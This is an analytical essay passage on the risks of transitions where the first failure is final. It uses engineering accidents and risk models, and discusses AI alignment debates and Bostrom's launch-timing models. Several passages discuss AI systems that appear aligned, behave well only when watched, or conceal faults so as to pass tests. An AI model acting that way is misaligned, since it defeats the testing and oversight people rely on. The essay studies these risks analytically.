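Limited use also reduces the harm when something goes wrong, as when the relief valve stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977 while the reactor was at low power.

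### When small failures help to prevent large ones

Correcting small failures prevents large ones only if the two share causes. On 20 April 2010, managers visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig praised its crew for seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. That evening a blowout killed 11 people. Preventing falls and crushed fingers does little to prevent blowouts, so the injury record was almost irrelevant to the risk of one.

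Somebody also has to notice the warning and describe it well enough for others to act. The day before the Lion Air crash in 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of the same aircraft. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. But their written report did not mention that they had done this, or that a stall warning had continued for most of the flight.

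There also has to be enough time to correct the fault. The next Lion Air crew took off early the following morning. NASA had three months between the foam loss of October 2002 and Columbia's last launch, but it flew another Shuttle in the meantime without solving the problem.

Finally, the system must not behave in a new way at full scale. After closing the Millennium Bridge, engineers had gradually increasing numbers of people walk across one span. It stayed fairly steady with about 150 people, but the swaying grew quickly once there were a little over 160. Extrapolating from a test with 100 people, which would have shown almost nothing wrong, would have wrongly suggested that the bridge could handle larger crowds.

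Small models can mislead in the same way. Before the Space Shuttle's first flight in 1981, engineers tested scale models in wind tunnels, which could not fully reproduce the speed and heat of re-entry. During the flight, the Shuttle's nose pitched up more than the tests had predicted, and a flap at the rear had to move more than twice as far as expected to keep the craft balanced. The flap could move even further than that, so the crew came home safely. If the designers had allowed only for the predicted movement, the flight might have ended in disaster.

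Even when people fix every defect they find, hidden defects can leave much of the danger. Suppose a new system has 100 defects, each of which adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophic failure on first use. Sixty of them also cause small failures in tests or limited use, while the other 40 give no sign. Fixing those 60 would reduce the added risk from 10 percentage points to 4.

| What people do | Defects left | Summed risk of catastrophe | Small failures still occurring |
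|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10% | All |
| Completely fix every visible defect | 40 | 4% | None |
| Fix every visible defect with 70% effectiveness | 100, of which 60 are weaker | 5.8% | 30% of the original rate |
| Completely fix every visible defect and find half the hidden ones by analysis | 20 | 2% | None |

In the second row, small failures have stopped, but 40 percent of the original risk remains. Repeating the same tests for another ten years would not reduce that risk. The remaining risk could be larger, because the visible defects might account for less than 60 percent of the original risk. If they accounted for only 30 percent, fixing all of them would leave a 7 percent risk of catastrophe.

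Before a transition that allows only one attempt, people would have to find the hidden defects by analysis or by a different kind of test. At that stage, a method that finds 20 of the 40 hidden defects is more useful than one that finds all 60 visible defects again.

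## Which lessons carry over when the first failure is final

Aircraft, reactors and rockets became safer partly because people corrected the causes of earlier failures. If a transition that allowed only one attempt failed, nobody would be left to correct anything. Estimates of its chances should therefore be based on how often new technologies fail at first use, not on the much lower rates they reach after decades of service.

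The launch vehicle with 110 latent defects has about a 20 percent chance of failing on its first flight, but only about a 1.6 percent chance per flight after 1,000 flights. Anyone who knew only the later rate would underestimate the first flight's risk by a factor of about 12.

Now suppose the vehicle must fly 100 times and the first loss would end everything. In this example, engineers find a defect only when it destroys a vehicle. As long as every flight succeeds, they correct nothing, so the hundredth flight is as risky as the first. The chance of completing all 100 is about 2 in 10 billion. If losses were recoverable, engineers would lose about 11 vehicles over the same 100 flights, but correcting the defects they found would make later flights much safer.

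So it matters whether a one-chance transition resembles one flight or many. Removing the ten common defects beforehand would raise the chance of surviving the first flight from 80 to 98 percent, but the chance of surviving 100 flights would still be about 14 percent. People preparing for a single use can concentrate on common defects, which tests are fairly good at finding. If they need a long run without any loss, they also have to find the rare defects, which tests mostly miss. Bostrom's model is a case of single use, because in it superintelligence either kills everyone at launch or doesn't.

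The history behind this argument is complicated, because the Comet crashes and the accident at Three Mile Island motivated people to act at least as much as they provided information. The argument is also no reason to expect first use to be very dangerous, since early failure rates have ranged from about one flight in 6,000 for the Comet to nearly three in four for new companies' first rockets.

### Häfele and the limits of trial and error

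In the early 1970s, public opposition to nuclear power surprised many people who had spent their careers promoting it, including the German physicist Wolf Häfele. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), he took the objections seriously and argued that engineers could not make reactors safe in the way they had made other machines safe.

Häfele reasoned that engineers understand the laws that govern a control rod quite well. But to predict what a particular rod will do, they also need to know its exact condition and surroundings, just as someone predicting the fall of an apple needs to know its position and speed. Nobody can measure a rod's condition and surroundings completely. Engineers traditionally dealt with what they didn't know by building a machine, seeing how it failed and building a better one. Häfele thought this unacceptable for reactors, because the consequences of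 an error could be too large for any country and eventually for the globe.

Reactor engineers tested the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps separately instead. To draw conclusions about the whole plant, they had to make assumptions about how these parts would interact. A larger test needs fewer such assumptions, but according to Häfele its results apply less widely. At the extreme, a test of a complete plant shows only that one device worked at one time and place. He suggested calling such tests "happenings", and recalled that critics had made the same objection to the BORAX reactor experiments. Those experiments were more useful than the objection implies, since the 1954 test exposed a large error in the predicted energy release.

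The objection also matters less for something that people will use only once, because the test can be as specific as the event it imitates. The engineers who practised unfolding the Webb telescope's sunshield needed to know whether that one would open in space, not how sunshields behave in general. Their main worry was the remaining difference between the practice and the real event, such as the lack of gravity.

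Häfele accepted that engineers could add safeguards until the calculated risk fell below any number they chose, but said it would never reach zero. He called the remainder the "residual risk". He expected arguments about it to remain inconclusive because nobody could settle them by experience, and thought this explained why the public debate was so strange and heated.

He proposed comparing such risks with those people already live with and those of the alternatives. The comparison is easy for routine radiation. The American limit for a nuclear plant was 5 millirem a year, while natural sources gave people about 120, and moving from Pittsburgh to the Smoky Mountains could add another 50. As for the alternatives, he estimated that supplying the world with solar power would take an area about 20 times the size of West Germany and might change the climate in ways nobody could test beforehand.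 He thought it legitimate to go ahead with nuclear power on a very large scale if it compared well.

Häfele's case against trial and error proved too strong for reactors. Core melts did happen, and people survived them and learned from them, though the damage was great. He had good grounds for calling this way of learning unacceptable, but he was wrong to call it impossible, because that is true only when a failure leaves nobody alive to learn from it.

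In his 1980 article *No Moral Nukes*, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that trial and error is appropriate only if people have good reason to expect errors to be small and can recognise and correct them quickly. He thought nuclear power met neither condition, partly because radiation might do harm long before anybody noticed.

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe similar difficulties with environmental hazards. Some trials affect the whole planet, and some damage is practically permanent, as when chemicals contaminate underground water that takes centuries to renew. Convincing evidence of the harm done by the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and the United States was using more than 60,000 commercial chemicals, too many to watch closely. However, most of these difficulties only make learning slower or more expensive. After one town ruins its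 water supply, for example, other towns can still protect theirs.

Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* is about dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He argued that people can't manage such dangers by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Toby Ord made the same point in *The Precipice* (2020), and added that people have to estimate these risks without any record of past cases.

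Ord's book also lets us apply Häfele's comparison to a total loss. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. A one-chance transition with a 1 percent risk of failure would then be as dangerous as 10,000 years of natural hazards. Comparing it with natural risk is therefore not reassuring, unlike in the case of 5 millirem. Proceeding may still be right, because the alternatives may also carry large risks.

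### Wildavsky's reply

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought this line of argument was dangerous. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against error. He held that people learn only from errors. The first models of a new machine are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because somebody built the first. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a demand, and quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who had called the wish to think everything out before acting "a sick Hamlet's dream".

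Wildavsky contrasted anticipation with resilience, the capacity to overcome unexpected difficulties after they occur. He argued that the harms people can imagine vastly outnumber those that happen, so a society that tries to prevent them all will use up resources it later needs for the ones it missed. It will also lose the benefits of the technologies it forbids. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he developed this into a general theory in which people accept small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

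Precautions can also create dangers. Nichols and Wildavsky point out in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that every safety device added to a nuclear plant interacts with other parts of it, sometimes in ways that create new threats.

Most of these lessons depend on somebody surviving the error. Wildavsky mocked the demand for guarantees by comparing it to a gangster film in which "your first mistake will be your last". In a one-chance transition, that is literally true. He also wrote, as a warning about how little people can anticipate, that "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." People preparing for a one-chance transition are close to that position, since they have only theory and whatever tests are safe to run.

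His claim that nobody can foresee which hazards matter supports going ahead if failures are recoverable, because people will discover the real hazards and correct them. But if the first failure is final, the claim is a reason to expect a higher risk at first use, since the people going ahead have probably missed some of the hazards too.

His points about the drawbacks of precaution carry over better. Money and talent spent on preventing one catastrophe aren't available for preventing others, and a poorer society copes less well with all of them. The background hazard also continues during a postponement. His warning about safety devices becomes more serious, because nobody could correct a precaution that caused the failure.

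Wildavsky's main practical advice was variety. He wanted a country to have many sources of energy so that it could respond whatever happened to any one, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry. This advice can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose ten groups each adopt a different design, and each design has an independent 10 percent chance of failing. If a failure harms only the group that adopted the design, the others can carry on, and the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If any one failure destroys everybody, the chance of disaster is about 65 percent, and each additional design raises it.

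He seems to have recognised that there could be exceptions. In the letter, he suggests guarding against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they occur. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, imagine a society whose institutions or surroundings seem so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They say its members would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. A real one-chance transition would fit that description, whatever the state of the society's institutions.

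This still leaves the question of how to recognise an irreversible failure. Wildavsky was usefully suspicious of the label, because people who dislike a technology have an incentive to call its failures irreversible. He also objected to people adding extra caution after they finish a risk assessment. An assessment already weighs each outcome by how bad it is, so he thought the extra caution mainly protected whatever policy the assessor had preferred from the start.

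A precaution may also postpone a failure without preventing it. If a system's capacity to do harm doubles every year, a safeguard that delays the first failure by five years makes that failure 32 times as harmful. This is a good reason not to hide small failures in a system that is growing more powerful, but it doesn't justify leaving out the safeguard if people can use the five years to find the underlying fault.

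### Making early errors survivable

Morone and Woodhouse studied how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They found a fairly sensible mixture of anticipation and trial and error, though they had expected to find that officials had regulated badly. Officials tried from the start to limit the damage that errors could do, and often leaned towards caution. They tested for dangers instead of waiting for them to appear, chose which to tackle first, and learned from the errors that still occurred.

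Genetic engineering is their clearest success. In the mid-1970s, people feared that moving genes between organisms might start new epidemics. Researchers worked at first in laboratories designed to prevent escapes, with organisms unlikely to survive outside. These precautions made trial and error acceptable by keeping the likely errors small. After thousands of experiments with no known harm to health, the burden of proof had shifted to those who still thought the research unreasonably risky.

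Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that containment wouldn't work for threats to the atmosphere. They also consider whether the country had been lucky, or whether some harms had yet to appear. The country's good record is even weaker evidence about total losses, since nobody could have compiled a record that included one.

Another of their proposals, which doesn't require an accident, was for researchers to identify the unknowns on which a decision most depends and study those first. Before Three Mile Island, the whole argument about reactor safety depended on what a melting core would do, but hardly anybody had studied this. The industry had assumed that a melted core would go through the floor of the containment building. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that even if the whole core had melted, it would probably have solidified on the floor. Researchers could have investigated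 much of this beforehand, and they can do the same for a one-chance transition whenever they can isolate part of the problem and study it safely.

### Are past first uses a fair comparison?

Rockets provide most of the data on first use, and they may be unusually fragile. The payload of an orbital rocket is usually less than 5 percent of its weight at launch, so designers save weight wherever they can. They commonly make the structure of an uncrewed rocket strong enough for 1.25 times the expected load, compared with 1.5 times for an airliner. People who could build in wider margins might do much better on the first attempt.

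However, thin structures explain only part of the rockets' record. Of the 15 early failures that Cross and Vesely counted, eight involved the avionics or the separation of stages or the nose cover, where thicker metal would probably have helped little. Thicker metal also wouldn't have saved the first Ariane 5, which failed because of its guidance software, since designers can't strengthen software as they can a beam.

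A second objection is that developers take less care when they can recover from a failure, as SpaceX could with Starship. On this view, the record of uncrewed rockets makes a one-chance transition look riskier than it is, because a team that knew it had one chance would spend longer on tests.

Higher stakes probably do make people more careful to some extent, but not reliably. The first Shuttle flight carried a crew, and NASA's managers still misjudged its risk by a factor of thousands. Other crewed spacecraft had first flown without a crew, but a one-chance transition may not allow such a test.

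Inherited experience biases the record the other way, because the makers of most new airliners and rockets could learn from older ones. A transition without close predecessors might be more like the first attempts to land on Mars, where three of five programmes failed.

An intelligent adversary also differs from aircraft, reactors, rockets and natural forces such as wind because it looks for the cases a designer forgot, and it may behave well whenever it thinks somebody is watching. Airlines have faced hijackers and bombers, but they improved their defences partly by learning from earlier attacks.

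That would undermine the statistics of clean tests, which assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose developers think there is a 60 percent chance that a system is sound, a 30 percent chance that it has a fault the tests would reveal, and a 10 percent chance that it would behave well in tests but fail in use. If the system passes every test, the second possibility is ruled out. The probability that the system is sound rises to 86 percent, but the probability of a concealed fault also rises, from 10 to 14 percent. A thousand more passes of the same kind would change neither figure. The developers would need different evidence, such as an examination of how the system works internally.

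### The dispute over a first critical try

The possibility of such an adversary is central to the best-known version of the argument about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set it out in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Yudkowsky argues that developers have to get it right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is unaligned.

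He thinks people would solve the problem if they had a century to work and unlimited retries. He writes that he would accept a powerful and useful system with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for the guarantees that Wildavsky objected to. But he writes that the available methods are not on course to achieve even that level of safety.

Yudkowsky agrees that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but doubts that the lessons will still apply to stronger ones. Developers can train a system only in conditions where its errors aren't lethal, and must then rely on its good behaviour continuing in conditions where errors could be lethal. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, so new problems may appear and old ones may return after being fixed. One of his examples is a system that tries to deceive its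 developers by looking more aligned than it is.

His rough guess is that about half of such problems would stay hidden until after deception appears, if deception is about the median problem in order of appearance. Developers could try to provoke the later problems in the laboratory beforehand, but they would have to predict them all, reproduce them, and find solutions that also worked in the more dangerous system.

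The figure of one half is explicitly a guess from ignorance, and the outcome depends at least as much on how dangerous each hidden problem is. If 20 problems stayed hidden and each independently had a 1 percent chance of being fatal, the transition would still succeed about 82 percent of the time. If each had a 20 percent chance, it would succeed about 1 percent of the time. The historical record helps little in choosing between these levels of risk, because most latent defects in aircraft and rockets had no effect on most flights, while Yudkowsky expects an unaligned system to act against people whenever it can.

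The phrase "first critical try" also makes his scenario sound more like a single flight than it is. He expects other developers to catch up with the leader, and gives five more within two years as an illustration. One success would therefore be enough only if it prevented the others from building a dangerous system. Otherwise people would face a series of critical tries and would have to succeed at every one.

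Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can't learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. He says Yudkowsky often blurs these two claims. Christiano expects ordinary research to teach people a lot, and thinks having only one critical try makes the institutional problem much harder than the scientific one, because nothing forces developers to solve alignment before they go ahead.

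Yudkowsky's essay explicitly allows for learning from weaker systems, as Christiano does, but they disagree about how much of that learning would carry over to stronger ones. The nuclear record supports Christiano's concern about institutions, since the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor and the owner of Fukushima both had warnings and failed to act on them in time. The record is less relevant to the scientific disagreement, because those warnings concerned the same kinds of plant that later failed, so nobody had to infer the danger from much weaker machines.

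Discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, traces much of the disagreement to how hard developers would find it to stop at AI systems that can do research on their own but are not yet much more competent than people. If developers could stop there, they might use those systems to prepare for more dangerous ones. If progress continued quickly past that point, they would have little time to prepare.

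OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it once thought of AGI as a single moment. In that case, developers could only practise for the moment, and would have to treat weaker systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. By 2025 it instead expected a series of increasingly capable systems, and had concluded that the way to make the next one safe was to learn from the current one. It therefore releases systems step by step, which it calls iterative deployment.

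This is learning by doing across generations, as when the designers of the 707 learned from the Comet. It requires that people can recover from the failures at each step and that the lessons still hold at the next. Gradual progress makes the lessons more likely to hold, because each system resembles the one before it, but a small increase can still have a sudden effect, as it did on the Millennium Bridge. Even in a gradual series, some system would be the first that could kill everyone.

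The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a decisive moment more completely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They recommend resilience as the main protection against catastrophe and oppose limiting advanced AI to a few developers, partly because this would create single points of failure.

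Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation resembles Wildavsky's advice about variety, and it has the same weakness if one failure could destroy everybody. But they don't expect any single failure to be final, so they can accept the argument from first-use risk and still deny that it applies to AI.

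## How this changes the risk-reduction curve and the timing of a transition

People who get only one chance at a transition can still choose when to take it. Waiting gives them more time to prepare, but something else may destroy them first. Binder (2021), whom Bostrom cites, models this choice very simply. People can attempt the transition at any time, failure is final, and they want only to maximise their chance of getting through.

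Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that the transition fails if people attempt it after *t* years of preparation, and let *m* be the background hazard. People last *t* years with probability *e*<sup>−*mt*</sup>, so their overall chance of success is

*e*<sup>−*mt*</sup> (1 − *P*(*t*))

This is highest when

−*P*′(*t*) = *m*(1 − *P*(*t*))

The left side is the rate at which preparation removes risk. The right side is the risk added by waiting, which is the background hazard counted only in cases where an immediate attempt would have succeeded. While the left side is larger, people should keep preparing. When it is smaller, they may still have reason to wait if they expect the curve to become steeper soon.

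The table compares three curves that start from a 20 percent risk of failure, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. An immediate attempt would succeed 80 percent of the time. (The rates compound continuously.)

| How the risk of failure falls | Best wait | Risk at launch | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it falls 10% a year | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| A fifth never falls, and the rest falls 10% a year | 28 years | 5% | 92% |
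| All of it falls 2% a year | 72 years | 4.8% | 89% |

If all the risk falls at a constant rate *k*, people should go ahead once the risk reaches *m*/(*k* + *m*). The starting risk affects how long people wait, but not the risk they should finally accept.

Getting the date slightly wrong makes little difference. If all the risk falls 10 percent a year, going ahead ten years too early or too late lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point. The background hazard matters more. A government that believed it had a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and cared only about its own survival, would go ahead at a 9 percent risk of failure instead of 1 percent.

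### Why a floor and slow progress differ

The risk remaining at the best time to launch can be about 5 percent either because the curve has a floor or because it falls slowly.

The best time to launch depends on how fast waiting reduces the risk, and waiting does not reduce the 4 percentage points that make up the floor. People wait about two years less than they would without the floor, because extra time removes less risk. When progress is slow, by contrast, waiting always removes some risk, and people launch at 4.8 percent only because the background hazard of waiting longer outweighs the further reduction in risk.

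A safer world would therefore help much more when progress is slow than when the risk has a floor. If the background hazard were ten times lower, the best wait with progress of 2 percent a year would be about 185 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 0.5 percent. With the floor, the best wait would rise to 51 years, but the risk at launch would still be 4.1 percent.

More researchers can also help when progress is slow. To lower a floor, people have to change the transition itself or how they learn about it. They might build in wider margins, make the first failure recoverable, or invent a test that exposes a kind of fault that earlier tests missed.

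Very slow progress can also shorten the best wait. With progress of 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 79 years. At 0.5 percent it is only 36 years, and below 0.4 percent it is best to go ahead at once. Waiting more than 223 years couldn't beat an immediate attempt even if it made the transition perfectly safe, because the background hazard would have a 20 percent chance of striking in that time.

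The model assumes that people know the true risk. In practice, assessments miss some of it, and NASA analysts suggest that even a well-run project should expect to miss about half. Suppose a team thinks the initial risk is 20 percent when it is 40 percent, and preparation reduces the known and missed risks equally fast. The team would launch after 30 years when it should have waited 37, but it would lose only 0.3 percentage points by launching early. If the missed risk is instead a constant 4 percentage points, the team would launch believing the risk was 1 percent when it was 5 percent, and waiting longer would not have helped.

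### A curve with three parts

A more realistic curve combines different kinds of risk. Analysis and tests of parts can remove some risk before the system exists. People can remove more by studying the system once it is finished. Some faults show up only in full use, which is too late if people can't recover from the first failure.

Suppose the initial 20 percent consists of 8 percentage points that preparation alone can remove, 8 that need the finished system, and 4 that only full use would reveal. Preparation reduces its share by 10 percent a year. Engineers finish the system in year 10, and studying it then halves the second share every year. (Adding the parts is an approximation that works when each is small.)

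| Year | Removable by preparation alone | Removable by study of the finished system | Removable only by full use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 (system finished) | 2.9% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 14.9% |
| 11 | 2.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| 13 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 5.1% |

Past accidents help show what belongs in each column. Engineers could have found the Ariane 5 fault before the rocket existed, but they needed a finished fuselage to find the Comet's weak windows. The Shuttle's unexpected pitch on its first re-entry belongs closer to the last column. A margin like the spare movement of the Shuttle's flap can reduce the risk from faults that nobody has found, so preparation can lower the floor somewhat even though it can't identify the faults that make it up.

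With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the best time to launch is between years 21 and 22, at a risk of 4.9 percent. By then, studying the finished system has removed almost all the risk it can, so the date depends on the slower preparatory work. Finishing the system five years earlier would make hardly any difference.

This changes if waiting does much more harm. At a loss of 2.5 percent a year, roughly the rate at which people now alive will die, the best time to launch is about a year and a half after the system is finished, and the risk at launch is 9.4 percent. Finishing the system five years earlier would then bring the launch forward by almost five years and raise the chance of success from 68 to 76 percent. The same technical facts can therefore support either a long period of preparation or a race to build the system followed by a short pause, depending on what people count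 as a harm of delay.

Studying the finished system may also be dangerous. If studying it added a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe to the original background hazard, the best time to launch would be less than three years after finishing the system instead of more than eleven. The risk at launch would then be 7.4 percent. A long study period is useful only if people can contain the system while they study it.

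### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts only the expected years of life of people now alive. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 1,400 years after a successful launch, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below about 97 percent.

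When people can wait, the best time in his simplest model satisfies

−*P*′(*t*) = *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*(*t*)) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a success, 1/1,400. Apart from the small last term, this is Binder's condition with ordinary death in place of the background hazard. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best wait is about 8 months, and the risk at launch is 18.6 percent. For almost the same curve, Binder's model gave a wait of 30 years and a risk at launch of 1 percent.

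The best time to launch also depends on who is choosing. If people's death rates stayed constant, someone with 12 years left would prefer to launch at any risk below about 44 percent, while someone with 55 years left would wait until the risk fell to about 14 percent. Bostrom accepts that the old and sick would benefit from an earlier launch than the young and healthy would, and notes that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date.

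In one scenario of Bostrom's fuller model, people work for five years before the system exists, and risk falls 5 percent a year. Risk then falls 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent for one year, 5 percent for five years and 2 percent from then on. Bostrom also discounts the future, assumes that life would be better after a success, and makes people somewhat averse to risk.

| Risk at the start of the scenario | Best pause once the system exists |
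|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 9.4 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years |

Across his eight scenarios, many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when the assumed rate of progress drops. The lengths of these pauses therefore depend mostly on the timetable he assumed, and they would change if the rapid phase lasted three years instead of 3.6 months.

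If people could also speed up the work before the system exists, the best plan in this scenario, for an initial risk of 20 percent, would be to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on researchers learning much faster from the finished system than from its predecessors, and on somebody being able to pause. Bostrom thinks any developer's current lead is only a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement between competitors.

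He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or it might move the work to secret military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. For these reasons, he says the models don't justify any particular policy by themselves.

### Letting tests decide the date

People will probably not know how risky the finished system is. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that its risk when it first exists has one of seven values, from 1 to 99 percent, which people initially consider equally likely. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. After each test, they update their estimate by Bayes' rule and decide whether to launch or keep working.

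In the scenario with five years of earlier work at 5 percent a year, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because good results allow some early launches, and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People still do better on Bostrom's measure, because they gain more from launching earlier than they lose from the extra risk.

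The gains from testing are small, from 0.06 to 3.6 percent of expected utility. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive, and adds that real tests could also help researchers decide what to work on. But his model may overstate the gains, because he assumes that a safer system is more likely to pass. A system that conceals its faults during tests could pass every time.

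The main benefit of testing is that people no longer have to choose a date in advance. They can launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones. This works only if bad results can stop a launch. Engineers warned about the cold before Challenger's last flight, but the launch went ahead.

### Does the record support a rapid phase?

Bostrom gives two reasons to expect fast progress once the system exists. Researchers can experiment on the system itself, and they can use its abilities to speed up their own work. Aircraft and rockets offer some evidence about the first reason but none about the second, since no aircraft has helped to find its own defects.

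The Duane and Crow growth curves have roughly the shape Bostrom assumes, with the fastest progress at the beginning. The table compares his assumed rates with a curve that has a growth rate of 0.34, the average in military programmes. It shows how much of the risk remains at different times after engineers finish the system, assuming they test it at a steady pace.

| Time since the system was finished | Bostrom's assumption | Growth curve, after one month's worth of earlier testing | Growth curve, after one year's worth of earlier testing |
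|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years | 70% | 60% | 91% |
| 1.3 years | 52% | 38% | 75% |
| 6.3 years | 40% | 23% | 51% |

Bostrom's figures lie between the two growth curves, so his rapid phase is not especially optimistic by this standard. How much people learn in the first few months depends heavily on what they already know. If they have already learned a lot from testing earlier versions, the finished system will start out safer, but they will have less left to learn quickly.

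This is weak support, because the growth curves come from failures that engineers could see and survive. The curves provide little evidence about faults that appear only in full use, which make up the risk that advance preparation cannot remove.

Finding a fault can also be much quicker than fixing it. The redesigned Comet entered service more than four years after the crashes. Software is probably a better guide to AI than aircraft structures are, and the Shuttle's programmers removed most of the potentially fatal errors before the first flight. But they had a detailed specification of what the software should do, so they could recognise an error.

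The early failure rates of new rockets, between a tenth and a third even for experienced developers, give a rough idea of how much risk can remain after people have studied a finished system. Some developers could have tested for longer, so these rates don't measure the lowest risk that could be reached. They also show that people don't always use the time well, even when they have the real system available.

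### Objections to Bostrom's timing

The most common objection in the comments on the online version of Bostrom's paper is that he counts the wrong things. Jan Kulveit argues that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a sum of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom replies that he is analysing one part of a more complicated morality and doesn't endorse the sum as a complete view of what matters. He adds that people who care about their children may also care about parents who would benefit from an earlier launch.

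Another commenter rebuilt the simplest model to see how much concern for future generations changes the best wait. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best wait is 8 months for people who consider only their own life expectancy. The risk at launch is then 18.6 percent, and their life expectancy is 1,120 years. If they would give up 10 percent of that life expectancy for the sake of future generations, the best wait rises to 11 years. The risk at launch falls to about 6 percent, and their life expectancy falls to about 1,008 years.

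In the same discussion, Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of people who die. In the go/no-go model, a 97 percent chance that everybody dies is then just as bad as the certain death of 97 percent of people. But the second disaster would leave survivors who could rebuild and learn from it, while the first would probably leave nobody. A model that counts only the life-years of existing people can't distinguish a final failure from a recoverable one that kills as many people on average, and this distinction is especially important for one-chance transitions. Bostrom answers that he meant to show only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that this doesn't make such a risk acceptable.

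Several commenters think he neglects other ways to live longer, such as better medicine. In his own results, if the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as the system existed, the best pause for an initial risk of 80 percent would rise from 2.2 to 7.4 years in the scenario above, and to 22 years with a lower discount rate. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so he in effect assumes in his main tables that it won't happen. He agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer.

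If safety is improving, people won't put off the launch forever just because each year's population repeats the same calculation. In the simple model, people launch when the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of work brings them closer to it, so each year's population would choose a shorter delay than the last. People could still procrastinate for other reasons, and Bostrom worries that a single powerful body with control over the date might keep finding reasons to put it off.

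### Learning before adoption or through it

A new technology can also spread gradually through an economy instead of arriving in one launch. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

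Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster. If *μ* is the current probability that one is coming and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if so, then each year without a disaster reduces *μ*:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

With an initial probability of 20 percent and an arrival rate of 10 percent a year, *μ* falls to about 8 percent after ten quiet years and 3 percent after twenty. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it:

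*αQ*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) − (*α* − *δ*)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The *Q*s are the quality of the new and old technologies and the *g*s are their growth rates. *α* is how well the new technology suits the sector, *δ* is the damage it would do there in a disaster, *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and *ρ* is the discount rate.

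Suppose both technologies start with a quality of 1 and grow at 3 and 2 percent a year, with *α* at 1.2, *η* at 0.5 and *ρ* at 5 percent. A sector with a potential damage of 2 should adopt the new technology after about 10 years, while a sector with a damage of 4 should wait about 17. Adoption therefore begins in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as people become fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

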